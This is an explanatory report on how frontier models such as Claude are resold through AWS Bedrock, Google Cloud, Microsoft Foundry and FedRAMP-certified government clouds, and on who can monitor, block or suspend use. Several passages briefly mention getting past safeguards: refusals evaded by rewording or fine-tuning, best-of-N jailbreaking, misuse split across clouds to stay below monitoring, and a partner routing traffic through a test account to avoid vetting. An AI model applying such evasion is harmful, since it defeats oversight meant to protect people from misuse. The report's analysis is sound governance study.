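# Cloud companies as gatekeepers of AI use: who enforces, overrides or evades the rules when a model is resold

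## How a model reaches its users through a cloud company

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The handful of companies that develop them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are known in the field as labs. Each lab publishes a usage policy, its written rules on what customers may do with its models. Many customers, however, buy access from a cloud company instead of the lab. Cloud companies rent out computing power from their own data centres, and the three largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A cloud company that offers another firm's model to its customers is a cloud reseller. The lab's rules must then be applied through a business that has its own customers, contracts and rules.

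How well the rules on a model's use work depends a good deal on who runs the model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable chips can run it. Whoever runs the model handles the text of every request and answer, and so can read, store or block that text. A cloud company may sell a model that the lab still runs, so the name on the invoice doesn't reliably show who runs it.

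### One request, four routes

Suppose an analyst at a government agency asks a model to summarise a file of intercepted messages. The example is invented, but it is close to the real line between permitted and prohibited use. Several labs restrict surveillance, and AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* lists law enforcement analysts who review threatening messages among the legitimate users a model may turn away. For such a request, it matters who can see it, who can block it, who can close the account it came from, and whose contract binds the analyst.

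If the agency buys directly from the lab, the lab operates the service that receives the request, screens the request with its own software, and can suspend the agency's account if it objects. The lab can usually keep a record too, unless the agency has negotiated zero data retention, under which the lab stores no prompts or outputs after serving the request.

Now suppose the agency already has an AWS account and picks the same model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. AWS runs each lab's models in a dedicated account that the lab cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. So the analyst's request stays with AWS. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to check traffic automatically, to have its staff review flagged traffic for some models, and to suspend a customer's access. The lab can still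 stop supplying the model altogether. InfoQ (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to two Claude models for all users, citing a US export control directive. Whether a lab can have a single customer removed depends on its contract with the cloud company.

Amazon sells a second product, Claude Platform on AWS, for which it handles login and billing while Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. Google Cloud sells Claude in both forms. Government buyers may have little choice between them, though, because AWS's compliance certifications do not cover the version that Anthropic runs. AWS therefore directs customers who need coverage under FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, to Bedrock, the arrangement that gives Anthropic the least visibility.

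The agency may deal with neither the lab nor the cloud company. It may instead have bought an intelligence-analysis program from a defence contractor, which holds the account with the lab or the cloud company. The program sends the analyst's messages to a model along with the contractor's own instructions. Whoever runs the model receives the text but may not know which of the contractor's customers sent it, and closing the account would cut them all off. The agency has signed the contractor's terms, so the lab's usage policy reaches the analyst only if the contractor has agreed to pass it on.

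Finally, a cloud company can put a copy of the model in a segregated government cloud, meaning data centres and networks set apart for government work. The degree of separation varies. In September 2026 AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.1 in GovCloud (US), its cloud region for US government work, and noted that Anthropic's extra policies on data retention, safety review and access apply to the model wherever customers can get it. Some government networks have no connection to the public internet. Prompts and warnings from those networks reach the lab only if someone deliberately takes them off the network, and the lab cannot shut the model off remotely. The agency, or the firm that operates the system for it, can see how the model is used and can shut it off.

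| Route | Who can see the request | Who can block it | Who can close the account | Whose contract binds the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab's |
| Through a cloud that runs the model | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company; the lab can withdraw the model | Cloud company's, usually with the lab's terms attached |
| Through a cloud, but the lab runs the model | Lab | Lab | Lab or cloud company | Lab's, plus the cloud's billing terms |
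| Inside a contractor's product | Contractor and whoever runs the model | Contractor and whoever runs the model | Contractor; its supplier can cut off the contractor as a whole | Contractor's |
| Copy in a government cloud with no internet link | Agency or its operator | Agency or its operator | Agency or its operator | The government's contract with its supplier |

### Three kinds of limit

The model itself may refuse the analyst's request on any of these routes, an obstacle the table leaves out. Labs train their models to refuse certain requests, and the result of that training is stored in the weights, so it is copied with them. A copy on a sealed network will refuse roughly what the same model refuses on the lab's website, unless the lab supplied a version with different training or someone has since altered it.

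Refusals trained into a model are durable but imprecise. AWS concedes that these mechanisms "can't distinguish between malicious intent and legitimate business need", so an analyst with a warrant and a stalker with a stolen phone may get the same answer. Determined users can also get past them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collects research in which users evaded refusals by rewording their prompts. Other researchers weakened refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the customer chooses. They did this through an ordinary customer interface, without holding the model's weights.

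Abuse monitoring, the automated or human checking of prompts and outputs for forbidden use, does not move with the model, because somebody has to run it. Once AWS runs the model, AWS's monitoring replaces the lab's, and on a sealed network there is no monitoring unless the operator sets it up. Monitoring is probably the most serious thing a lab loses when it gives up running its model, because it can detect patterns across requests. A hundred harmless-looking summaries might together amount to tracking one person, and a model's refusals would be unlikely to catch that because they respond to one conversation at a time.

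The usage policy is contractual, so it formally applies to the final user only if each agreement between the lab and that user repeats it. Even then, a lab that cannot see the requests will seldom learn of a breach. Klyman describes this problem for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose developers have few ways to monitor use when another organisation runs them. The policy still has some effect. Klyman expects most companies to comply out of legal caution, and most users do not want to do what the rules forbid. This gives a lab some assurance about a bank or a hospital, but less about an agency whose lawyers have concluded that the use is lawful and that the supplier's policy should not prevent it.

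### What usage policies looked like in 2024

Klyman's study is the fullest early survey of these policies, and it describes them as they stood in April of that year. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers and recorded every distinct use that they prohibited, 127 in all. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of these restrictions and OpenAI's 46, while that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained 6. Only seven of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited surveillance. Klyman names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the research institute AI2 among the developers that restricted some form of it. Under most of the policies, no specific rule on surveillance would have covered the analyst's request, and under the rest it would have been debatable whether one did.

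This variety complicates enforcement for a reseller. Klyman compared each pair of policies by the share of the 127 categories on which they matched, meaning that both prohibited the use or neither did. AWS was then distributing its own models and those of Anthropic and five other outside developers. Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on less than 60 per cent of categories, which is low given that the measure counts uses that neither policy prohibits as matches. AWS could have enforced each lab's rules separately, or applied the strictest version of every rule to every model, but Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had built tools to enforce other firms' policies. AWS has since moved some way towards doing so. It now states that its automated checks may look for breaches of the model providers' policies as well as its own, though the word "may" commits it to very little.

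Klyman found that labs' contracts with distributors often included use restrictions, but could not establish how far these contracts altered the lab's public policy. A lab might also grant private exceptions to a customer in a restricted industry, such as a weapons manufacturer, while regulators and the public still assumed that the published rules applied. In an April 2024 post with the same title, Klyman reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

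### Cloud companies as regulators' intermediaries

So far the cloud company has appeared as a complication for the lab. A group of researchers saw it as an opportunity for governments. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that the law should give "compute providers", the firms that supply the computing power for AI, a formal part in regulating it. Governments mostly rely on what AI companies report about themselves. Computing hardware is easier to check: it is physical and countable, its owner can deny access to it, and a small number of firms hold most of it. Banks already identify their customers and query suspicious payments on the state's behalf, and airlines check passengers and refuse boarding. Heim and colleagues proposed four comparable roles for compute providers:

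- **Securer:** protecting weights and other sensitive data against theft.
- **Record keeper:** retaining basic information on who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
- **Verifier:** actively checking customers' identities and whether their activity matches what they reported.
- **Enforcer:** restricting or cutting off customers who break the rules, whether those are the law's or the provider's own terms of service.

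They then asked which of these a provider could do with existing technology. They considered closing an account "highly feasible" because providers already do it, and they said the same of record keeping. Distinguishing a large training run from the everyday running of a model also looked achievable. Acting against a particular model for dangerous behaviour did not look achievable unless the provider directly inspected the customer's code or data.

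Heim and colleagues' proposal covers firms that rent out raw hardware for building or running frontier models. It excludes services that offer a ready-made model, though it says the same capacities could help if governments wanted to regulate those too. A reseller is better placed than a hardware provider in one respect, because on a service like Bedrock it runs the model and the prompts pass through its own systems. But extending the proposal to resale is not simple, because much of its appeal comes from sorting customers by how much computing they use. It drew on Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US measure that required reports on foreign customers' training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that a developer of next-generation models would have to spread its work over more than ten providers to stay under such a threshold, which would be hard to do unnoticed.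 Summarising a file of messages takes very little computing, no more than any other summary, so a reseller can detect it only by examining content, potentially that of every customer.

That makes the privacy objection stronger for resale than for the original scheme. Lu (2025) notes in *Compute Monitoring* that the Trump administration revoked the order, and argues that it could be an unconstitutional search if the US government compelled cloud companies to inspect customers' data. The argument is strongest where customers have encrypted their data or used confidential computing, hardware that keeps data sealed even from the cloud's own staff. The government could probably require companies to report basic measurements, such as processing power or training time, but forcing a company to build a decryption tool would probably be compelled speech. The constitutional claim seems weak against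 a reseller that screens prompts to enforce its own terms, because the inspection serves the reseller's own purpose, but it would be stronger if the screening began on government orders.

Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing would ease the conflict by letting customers prove facts about their work without revealing it, but they acknowledged that this needed more research. For now, the technology mainly stops the provider from seeing customers' work, which protects privacy but makes verification harder. Businesses also care about privacy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan, drawn up with more than 100 customers, to keep the data used for misuse monitoring in cloud storage that the customer controls.

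A cloud company also has to want to enforce the rules. Heim and colleagues accept that a provider and a lab that are the same firm or close partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for the providers themselves. Such partnerships are normal at the frontier. Staff at the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, counted more than $20 billion of investment across three of them: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. A reseller also has a more ordinary reason not to enforce a lab's policy, because it earns money on each request and enforcement reduces that revenue.

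Market concentration is harder to classify, because the proposal depends on it. A few large providers make a convenient choke point, a place in the supply chain where one party can stop a use or a user. Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) treats the same concentration as a market failure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 67 per cent of the market, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, and their parent companies are suppliers, customers, competitors and investors of the firms that depend on them. New duties could entrench them further if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Heim and colleagues recognised that risk but expected a limited effect, because their rules would touch only the very largest computing jobs. That reasoning would not apply to a duty to screen resold models. Ramzanali still wants cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as part of a package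 of proposed legislation that would also impose neutrality requirements on them and separate their cloud businesses from the rest of the parent company.

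## Commercial sale on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

A company that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock has one contract with AWS, which runs the service and bills for it, and another with Anthropic. AWS (2026) classes outside developers' models as "Third-Party Content" in its May 2026 service terms, and by using one, a customer agrees to the terms attached to it. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for renting models, also sell Claude, but Anthropic's role in running and monitoring it differs considerably across the three services.

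### Who sells the model, and on whose terms

AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists the seller of each model family. Anthropic, Cohere, AI21 Labs, Luma AI, Stability AI and Twelve Labs sell their own models. AWS sells DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Google's Gemma, several Nvidia models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. According to AWS's *Use product ID condition keys to control access*, customers get OpenAI's closed models through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for other companies' software, but need no Marketplace subscription for gpt-oss.

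How many contract terms come with a model depends on who sells it. For DeepSeek and Qwen, AWS links to the developer's public licence, and for gpt-oss it also links to a usage policy. Anthropic attaches a full agreement, dated August 2025, that incorporates its usage policy and its list of supported countries. Customers must answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and what they use the model for. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer, or anyone using the customer's product, is breaking the usage policy. It may also end the agreement without giving a reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it believes the law forbids it to supply the customer. If a third party sues Anthropic over a use that broke the policy, the customer must defend the claim.

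Anthropic's suspension clause doesn't specify how Anthropic would suspend a customer on a service that AWS runs. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and Twelve Labs, which makes video models, each explicitly reserve the right to require AWS to suspend a customer. Cohere first gives the customer 14 days to fix a material breach, unless it sees a risk of irreparable harm or a danger to other customers. Anthropic may have an equivalent right in its private contract with AWS, but its customer terms don't include one.

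A right to demand suspension helps a developer only if it has reason to suspect a breach. Cohere states in the same agreement that it will not receive customers' prompts or outputs, except what customers send it for technical support, and that AWS may give it usage data such as volumes. Twelve Labs has no access to prompts or outputs either. Both companies would depend heavily on someone else, such as AWS or a journalist, to report a breach.

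The published agreements are also only defaults. An order form or a private offer made through the marketplace takes precedence over Cohere's standard terms, and Google Cloud allows a separate agreement between the customer and Anthropic. Any of these could contain the kind of private exception Klyman warned about.

### What customers owe for their own users

Many Bedrock customers build products for other people. Under its customer agreement, AWS holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including activity by end users and activity that the customers never authorised. In its Responsible AI Policy, AWS (2025) also prohibits customers from using models, or allowing others to use them, for purposes such as intentional disinformation and "unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification". The policy covers third-party models as well as Amazon's own.

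The service terms add some narrower duties. Customers must give their users adequate privacy notices and obtain any consent the law requires. Customers and their users may not try to extract a model's weights or remove the watermarks and metadata that identify text or images as AI-generated. AWS can ask for information to check that a customer is complying.

Because of the word "unlawful", the analyst's agency is probably within AWS's policy if it has legal authority to read the intercepted messages, so any restriction would have to come from Anthropic's policy. AWS has been stricter with Rekognition, its own face recognition product. Its May 2026 terms keep a moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. They also prohibit sustained surveillance of a specific person without an independent review, such as a warrant, unless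 someone's life or safety is in immediate danger. AWS largely leaves such detailed limits on surveillance to the developer when it sells other companies' models.

These clauses make the customer liable for its users, but none requires it to copy Anthropic's usage policy into its own contracts. Cohere comes closer by treating any breach by a user as a breach by the customer, who must report it immediately and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting the user off.

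### How Bedrock checks for abuse

AWS begins its monitoring by automatically scanning requests and answers. This scanning may also cover other Amazon products that use Bedrock, such as the coding tool Kiro. AWS checks images for apparent child sexual abuse material. If it finds any, it may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority.

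What AWS stores depends on the model. It described three arrangements in the version of its abuse detection page that was current in early November 2026:

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps for abuse detection | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models released before Fable 5 | Nothing, under the standard arrangement | Nobody |
| OpenAI's closed models | Traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
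| Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems; AWS staff may read flagged traffic |

A classifier here is a program that sorts text into acceptable and suspect. The stored traffic goes through "offline" analysis, which runs after the model has answered. This analysis can lead to action against an account, but it can't stop the answer that raised suspicion.

Customers have to agree to human review before they can use Fable. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that customers can apply to a whole account in one region or to a single project. If they choose zero retention, requests to Fable 5 return an error. An administrator can also forbid staff to permit human review anywhere in the organisation, but the organisation then loses access to the models that require it. AWS says it carries out the review because some developers make it a condition of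 access, and that it reviews content only for those developers' models.

The contract allows AWS more review than the documentation describes. Under the terms in force from 1 September, as recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, customers agree that AWS may review inputs and outputs whenever it detects a potential violation, with no limit to particular models. The terms of May 2026 had no such sentence. The difference may be small in practice, since AWS can hardly review text it didn't keep, but customers who rely on the documentation are relying on AWS's current practice, not a contractual limit.

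If the checks suggest a violation, AWS may email the address on the customer's account to ask how the customer is using Bedrock. It may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the rules or doesn't reply. A large company could therefore have a product interrupted because nobody reads that inbox.

### What Anthropic cannot learn from Bedrock

AWS now says that retained inputs and outputs "are not shared with third-party model providers". But when Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, AWS told customers to switch on a setting that let it retain their data and share it with Anthropic, the model's developer, which required 30 days' retention and human review. Without that setting, AWS blocked requests to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer restrictions. The models were available for three days before the withdrawal over export controls.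 InfoQ raised the concern of teams that had picked Bedrock because their data stayed within AWS.

In its terms of 1 September, AWS dropped the clause under which customers consented to have content sent to Anthropic for abuse detection. The old sharing setting still exists so that customers who chose it need not change anything, but it no longer makes AWS share content with anyone.

Anthropic still gets some information about Bedrock customers. AWS may tell a developer about a customer's use of its model as long as it leaves out the content. In June 2026, according to ConductAtlas, AWS added a term that lets it share metadata with Anthropic from requests made by certain Anthropic products, such as the coding tool Claude Code, so that Anthropic can attribute usage to each product. AWS also says that Anthropic requires first-time customers to submit a form describing their intended use and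 giving a website address. Customers get access as soon as they submit the form, so nobody vets their answers beforehand, and those who connect through one of Bedrock's two main technical routes don't have to fill it in.

So Anthropic may know that a company uses Claude heavily and through which product, but not what the company asks it. Anthropic can't check whether AWS's classifiers miss breaches of Anthropic's policy, or read a suspicious conversation to find out how someone got past a refusal. It also can't readily connect an attacker on Bedrock with the same attacker on Google Cloud or on Anthropic's own service. If a customer fine-tunes a model through Bedrock, the developer has no access to the result, so it can't check whether the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. AWS's terms would let it tell Anthropic that it had suspended an account, since that involves no customer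 content, but they don't appear to require it to.

### Thirty days, and the exemption until December

The 30-day rule comes from Anthropic. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) applies the rule from 9 June 2026 to "Mythos-class models" on every platform that offers them, and to any future model of similar capability that Anthropic designates. Fable is in this class because it is the same underlying model as Mythos with extra safeguards, mainly on cyberattacks and biology. Older Claude models keep their previous terms. On Bedrock, for example, AWS stores nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, even if the customer's settings would allow it to.

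Customers objected, and Anthropic softened the rule at the start of September. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that enterprises had found it hard to use the models with sensitive information, and that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the scheme for keeping monitoring data in storage that the customer controls. The scheme wasn't ready, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. On Bedrock, zero data retention for these customers ends on 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to retain all of their traffic for up to 30 days for automated analysis, and to let them keep it in their own storage and under their own encryption keys.

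Anthropic decides which customers qualify for zero retention on Claude, even on Bedrock, where it cannot see the traffic. It therefore controls whether anyone keeps that traffic, which gives it considerable power over another firm's service. But it has to decide based on who the customer is, because it can't examine how they use the model.

Under the finished scheme, automated systems will examine a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or stolen login details. Any warning will go straight to the customer, whose own staff will investigate. The bank Wells Fargo said in a statement that Anthropic published with the announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Customers choose which parts to turn on. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets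 your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic charges nothing for the scheme, although customers who store the data themselves will pay their cloud company for the storage.

### Google Cloud

Google has separate monitoring rules for its ordinary models, its own frontier models and powerful models from other labs. For ordinary Gemini models, Google Cloud runs automated classifiers and may log a customer's prompts if they raise suspicion. It keeps those logs for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, instead of accepting the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default.

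The category "Google Frontier Models" contained only one model in the version of the rules that listed it, a variant of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google may log all prompts and responses for this model for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. Customers with a Master Agreement are again exempt from human review by default, and Google describes the arrangement as consistent with zero data retention.

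Google is stricter with other labs' most capable models, which it calls "Advanced AI". These include every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Some other recent Claude models also count when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Google keeps logs of every prompt and response to these models for up to 30 days, and authorised employees may read whatever the classifiers flag. The Master Agreement exemption doesn't apply. Someone with authority to bind the customer must accept a safety addendum before a project can use the models, and only the lab can approve an exemption for zero data retention. A customer who ignores a warning, or whose abuse is severe or repeated, can lose access to the AI platform or to all of Google Cloud.

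Google and the model's developer both run automated tools on the logs, so the developer has a monitoring role on Google Cloud that it lacks on Bedrock. It is less clear how much the developer sees. Google says customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must enable sharing of their prompts and responses with Anthropic, while Anthropic says retained data stays in Google Cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software examines the logs inside Google Cloud. Alternatively, Google's statement may be left over from June, when AWS had a similar requirement that it has since dropped. A customer choosing between the clouds on privacy grounds would want written confirmation of what Anthropic can see.

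In either case Google runs the service, at least for the version of Claude it hosts. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe Bedrock and Google's platform as environments that AWS and Google host and manage, and Anthropic disclaims responsibility for both.

### Microsoft Foundry

On Foundry, Anthropic runs Claude even when the computers belong to Microsoft. At first, Anthropic served Foundry customers from infrastructure it managed, while Microsoft handled login and billing. In mid-2026 the companies added an option that runs Claude in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that prompts and answers then pass through Azure's machines, but Anthropic remains the seller and operator and processes the data independently of Microsoft. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor, the legal term for a party that handles data on a customer's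 behalf. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* confirms the same.

Azure hosting therefore doesn't give Microsoft the role that AWS has on Bedrock. This arrangement is better for a lab that wants to enforce its policy, because the lab handles the requests itself and can apply its own checks. European customers have found it less attractive. InfoQ (2026) noted that Anthropic's guidance on keeping data within a region covered Bedrock and Google's platform but not Foundry. It also noted that Anthropic, as a US company, is subject to the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data held abroad.

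Microsoft treats OpenAI's GPT models differently, running and monitoring them itself as "Azure Direct Models". Its systems and staff analyse prompts and outputs for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a breach of its code of conduct. "Managed" customers, those with a dedicated Microsoft account team, may apply to have this monitoring modified. A customer who switches from GPT to Claude on the same platform therefore moves from Microsoft's supervision to Anthropic's.

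| Model and cloud | Who runs it | Who monitors it | Who can suspend a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS; Anthropic reserves the right in its terms |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, hosted by Google Cloud | Google | Google, with automated tools from Anthropic | Google; Anthropic reserves the right in its terms |
| Claude on Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic as operator; Microsoft through the Azure account |
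| GPT on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

The entries on suspension for Foundry are inferred from who runs the model and who controls the account, so the detailed contracts may divide the power to suspend differently. For GPT on Google Cloud, Google can suspend the customer, and both Google and OpenAI may run automated checks.

### Partners who resell the resale

Users can also buy AWS services through partners that resell them, often with advice and a single combined bill. In October 2025, AWS added Bedrock to what these partners could sell. AWS's announcement, Chen's *Amazon Bedrock Now Available for Partner Resale*, listed the developers covered, with a footnote stating that resale of Anthropic's models was "subject to certain limitations". Anthropic's own Bedrock terms forbid customers to resell its services without its express approval.

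In practice, a partner needs Anthropic's approval to resell Claude. Opti9, which obtained approval, said it could resell models from Cohere, Meta, Mistral and others immediately, but that Anthropic required partners to go through a separate application. Smaller firms can now resell Claude through distributors. In *Bringing Anthropic’s Claude to the channel through AWS*, Westcon-Comstor announced a reseller agreement that allows its own partners to offer Claude through AWS's resale programmes.

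The restriction also affected customers who weren't buying from a reseller in any ordinary sense. *When AI Access Becomes an Exercise in Irony* (2026), a blog post by an AWS partner, describes a customer that had built a working prototype with Claude but couldn't enable the model in its live account, because it was billed for that account through a partner Anthropic hadn't approved. An older test account still worked, so the partner routed the live system's requests through it. The post is one annoyed partner's version of events, but its technical point is sound. Anthropic was vetting the billing relationship, and the workaround didn't change how the customer used the model. Vetting partners tells Anthropic which companies sell its models and lets it drop one that behaves badly, but it reveals little about what the partner's customers do.

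### Is the retention worth it?

Anthropic argues on safety grounds that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be spread even more widely, over many sessions and accounts. A thief using a bank's stolen login also looks like the bank until someone compares the new traffic with the old.

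The argument for retention is hard to dispute in principle, since a system can't compare requests that nobody has kept. But it doesn't show that 30 days is the right period, or that anyone outside the customer needs to read the requests. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but hasn't said how many attacks retention caught that single-request checks missed. The argument is also somewhat weaker when a cloud company runs the model, because an attacker can split the work between Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own service, and AWS will see only the part that passes through Bedrock.

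The businesses Anthropic consulted generally accepted that monitoring is useful, but customers' objections are mainly about who holds the data. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Other rules restrict who may read privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety, and a reviewer at AWS or Anthropic is unlikely to have the necessary clearance. Customers could also switch to OpenAI, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to give way whether or not their objections were sound.

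There appear to be no published figures on how many customers AWS, Google or Microsoft has suspended for misusing a resold model. AWS and Google describe their powers to suspend customers but don't indicate how often they use them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether keeping thirty days of every customer's traffic catches serious attackers regularly or hardly ever.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks like a reasonable compromise when the customer is the likely victim. A bank has a strong reason to follow up a warning that someone has stolen its credentials, and its security staff probably know its normal traffic better than AWS does. The compromise is much weaker when the customer's own management has approved the forbidden use, because the warning goes to the organisation responsible for it. A surveillance project might not trigger a warning at all, since Anthropic's list of targeted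 misuse is mostly cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen accounts. How well the programme works therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts. The sectors it says it consulted include banking, retail, hospitals and the public sector.

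## FedRAMP: how a model is admitted to a US government cloud

Before a US federal agency puts its data into a commercial cloud service, someone has to check that the service is secure. FedRAMP spares each agency from repeating the whole check. It is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. FedRAMP reviews evidence about a service, such as how the provider controls logins and responds to break-ins, and its public marketplace lists the services that pass.

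Passing FedRAMP doesn't by itself allow any agency to use a service. FedRAMP complains in *What's Changing in 2026* that "far too many people" took its authorisation for a blanket acceptance of risk across the government, and it now calls its own finding a "certification". An authorisation to operate is a separate decision, in which an agency official accepts the risk of using the service in one of the agency's own systems. A 2022 law directs agencies to lean towards accepting services that FedRAMP has already cleared, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025), but an agency can still demand more.

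On Rev5, the older route to certification, a provider usually needs an agency to sponsor it, and both the agency and FedRAMP review the evidence. On the newer route, FedRAMP 20x, FedRAMP certifies the service without a sponsor. Schellman's *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together*, a guide from a security assessment firm, lists finding a sponsor among the biggest barriers to entering the federal market.

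### Security levels

For years, FedRAMP sorted services into three baselines based on the harm that would result if someone stole, altered or blocked access to the data. Low meant limited harm, Moderate serious harm, and High severe or catastrophic harm. The analyst's intercepted messages would probably call for Moderate or High. In 2026, FedRAMP replaced the baselines with certification classes: B for Low, C for Moderate and D for High, plus an entry-level class A (FedRAMP, 2026). Most companies still use the old names. A High certification involves more than 400 security controls, according to a FedScoop report on the AI company xAI.

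The Pentagon has its own scale of impact levels, which builds on FedRAMP's baselines. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and level 5 covers the more sensitive part of it along with unclassified national security systems. A FedRAMP High certification doesn't automatically qualify a service for levels 4 and 5. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud’s Vertex AI* (2025) announced that Claude was approved on Google Cloud for FedRAMP High, but only for level 2 on the Pentagon's scale.

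FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, so a company can't use a FedRAMP certification to put a model on a classified network. The Pentagon runs its own approval process for level 6 (secret) systems, and the intelligence agencies have theirs for top secret systems.

### Boundaries and inherited controls

An assessor examines everything inside a service's authorisation boundary, meaning the machines, software, connections and people that handle government data. A company that builds its service on a certified cloud inherits some controls from that cloud and doesn't have to prove them again. For instance, a software company renting space in an AWS data centre can rely on AWS's evidence for the locks and guards, but it still has to show that it manages its own user accounts properly and fixes flaws in its own code. The two firms share other controls, such as logging, where AWS may supply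 a tool that the software company has to switch on and check.

Labs that hand their models to a cloud company can skip even that remaining work. Anthropic's *Claude for government* describes AI models as "software components, not cloud services", so the certification belongs to the platform that hosts the model rather than to the model itself.

This explains why the labs first reached agencies through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By mid-2024 FedRAMP had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, and more than 75 others that already had an agency's approval were waiting for its review (FedRAMP, 2025). The big clouds had been through the process long before. Google Cloud, for example, has held a High certification since December 2019, according to its *FedRAMP overview*. A lab with a new chatbot could look for a sponsor and join the queue, or supply a model to a company already in the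 marketplace. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft's cloud for ChatGPT Gov, a chat interface that agencies install and manage in their own Azure environments.

Palantir, a defence and data analysis contractor, also hosts Anthropic's software. Its FedStart programme lets software companies run their products inside Palantir's certified environment, and FedScoop reported that Anthropic had joined it with Google Cloud as a partner. The resulting product, Claude for Government, carries Anthropic's name but is listed in the marketplace under Palantir's name.

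Since November 2026, FedRAMP (2026) has listed the third-party resources within each service's assessed scope, along with how the service uses them. An agency buying a contractor's analysis program can therefore check more easily which outside services the program uses.

### Claude's approval in June 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic announced in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) that agencies could use Claude for work at FedRAMP High and at Defense Department impact levels 4 and 5. The models ran on Bedrock in AWS's GovCloud region, and the approval was based on Amazon's authorisations. FedScoop reported the news as Amazon receiving federal authorisations that allowed the use of Claude and Meta's Llama models. AWS had already posted the approvals on 23 May in *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025).

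AWS's notice covered two Claude models, two Llama models and several Bedrock features, including Guardrails, which lets customers filter prompts and answers. AWS could run Llama without Meta's help because Meta publishes the weights, whereas Anthropic had to supply Claude's private weights. The security approval still treated the two families alike. It concerned how AWS ran the models, so neither lab had a continuing role in it.

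The approved Claude models were also fairly old: Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. Anthropic had released Claude 4 the day before AWS posted its notice, but could tell government customers only that it "may be added in the future".

### What the controls cover

Most FedRAMP controls come from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards institute. The access controls determine who can log in and what each person may do. The audit controls require records of what happened, when, where and which user was responsible. The incident response controls cover detecting and reporting a security breach. According to Mondaq, an April 2026 proposal would require High services to report an incident within 15 minutes to an hour, depending on its severity, while a Low service could have up to a business day.

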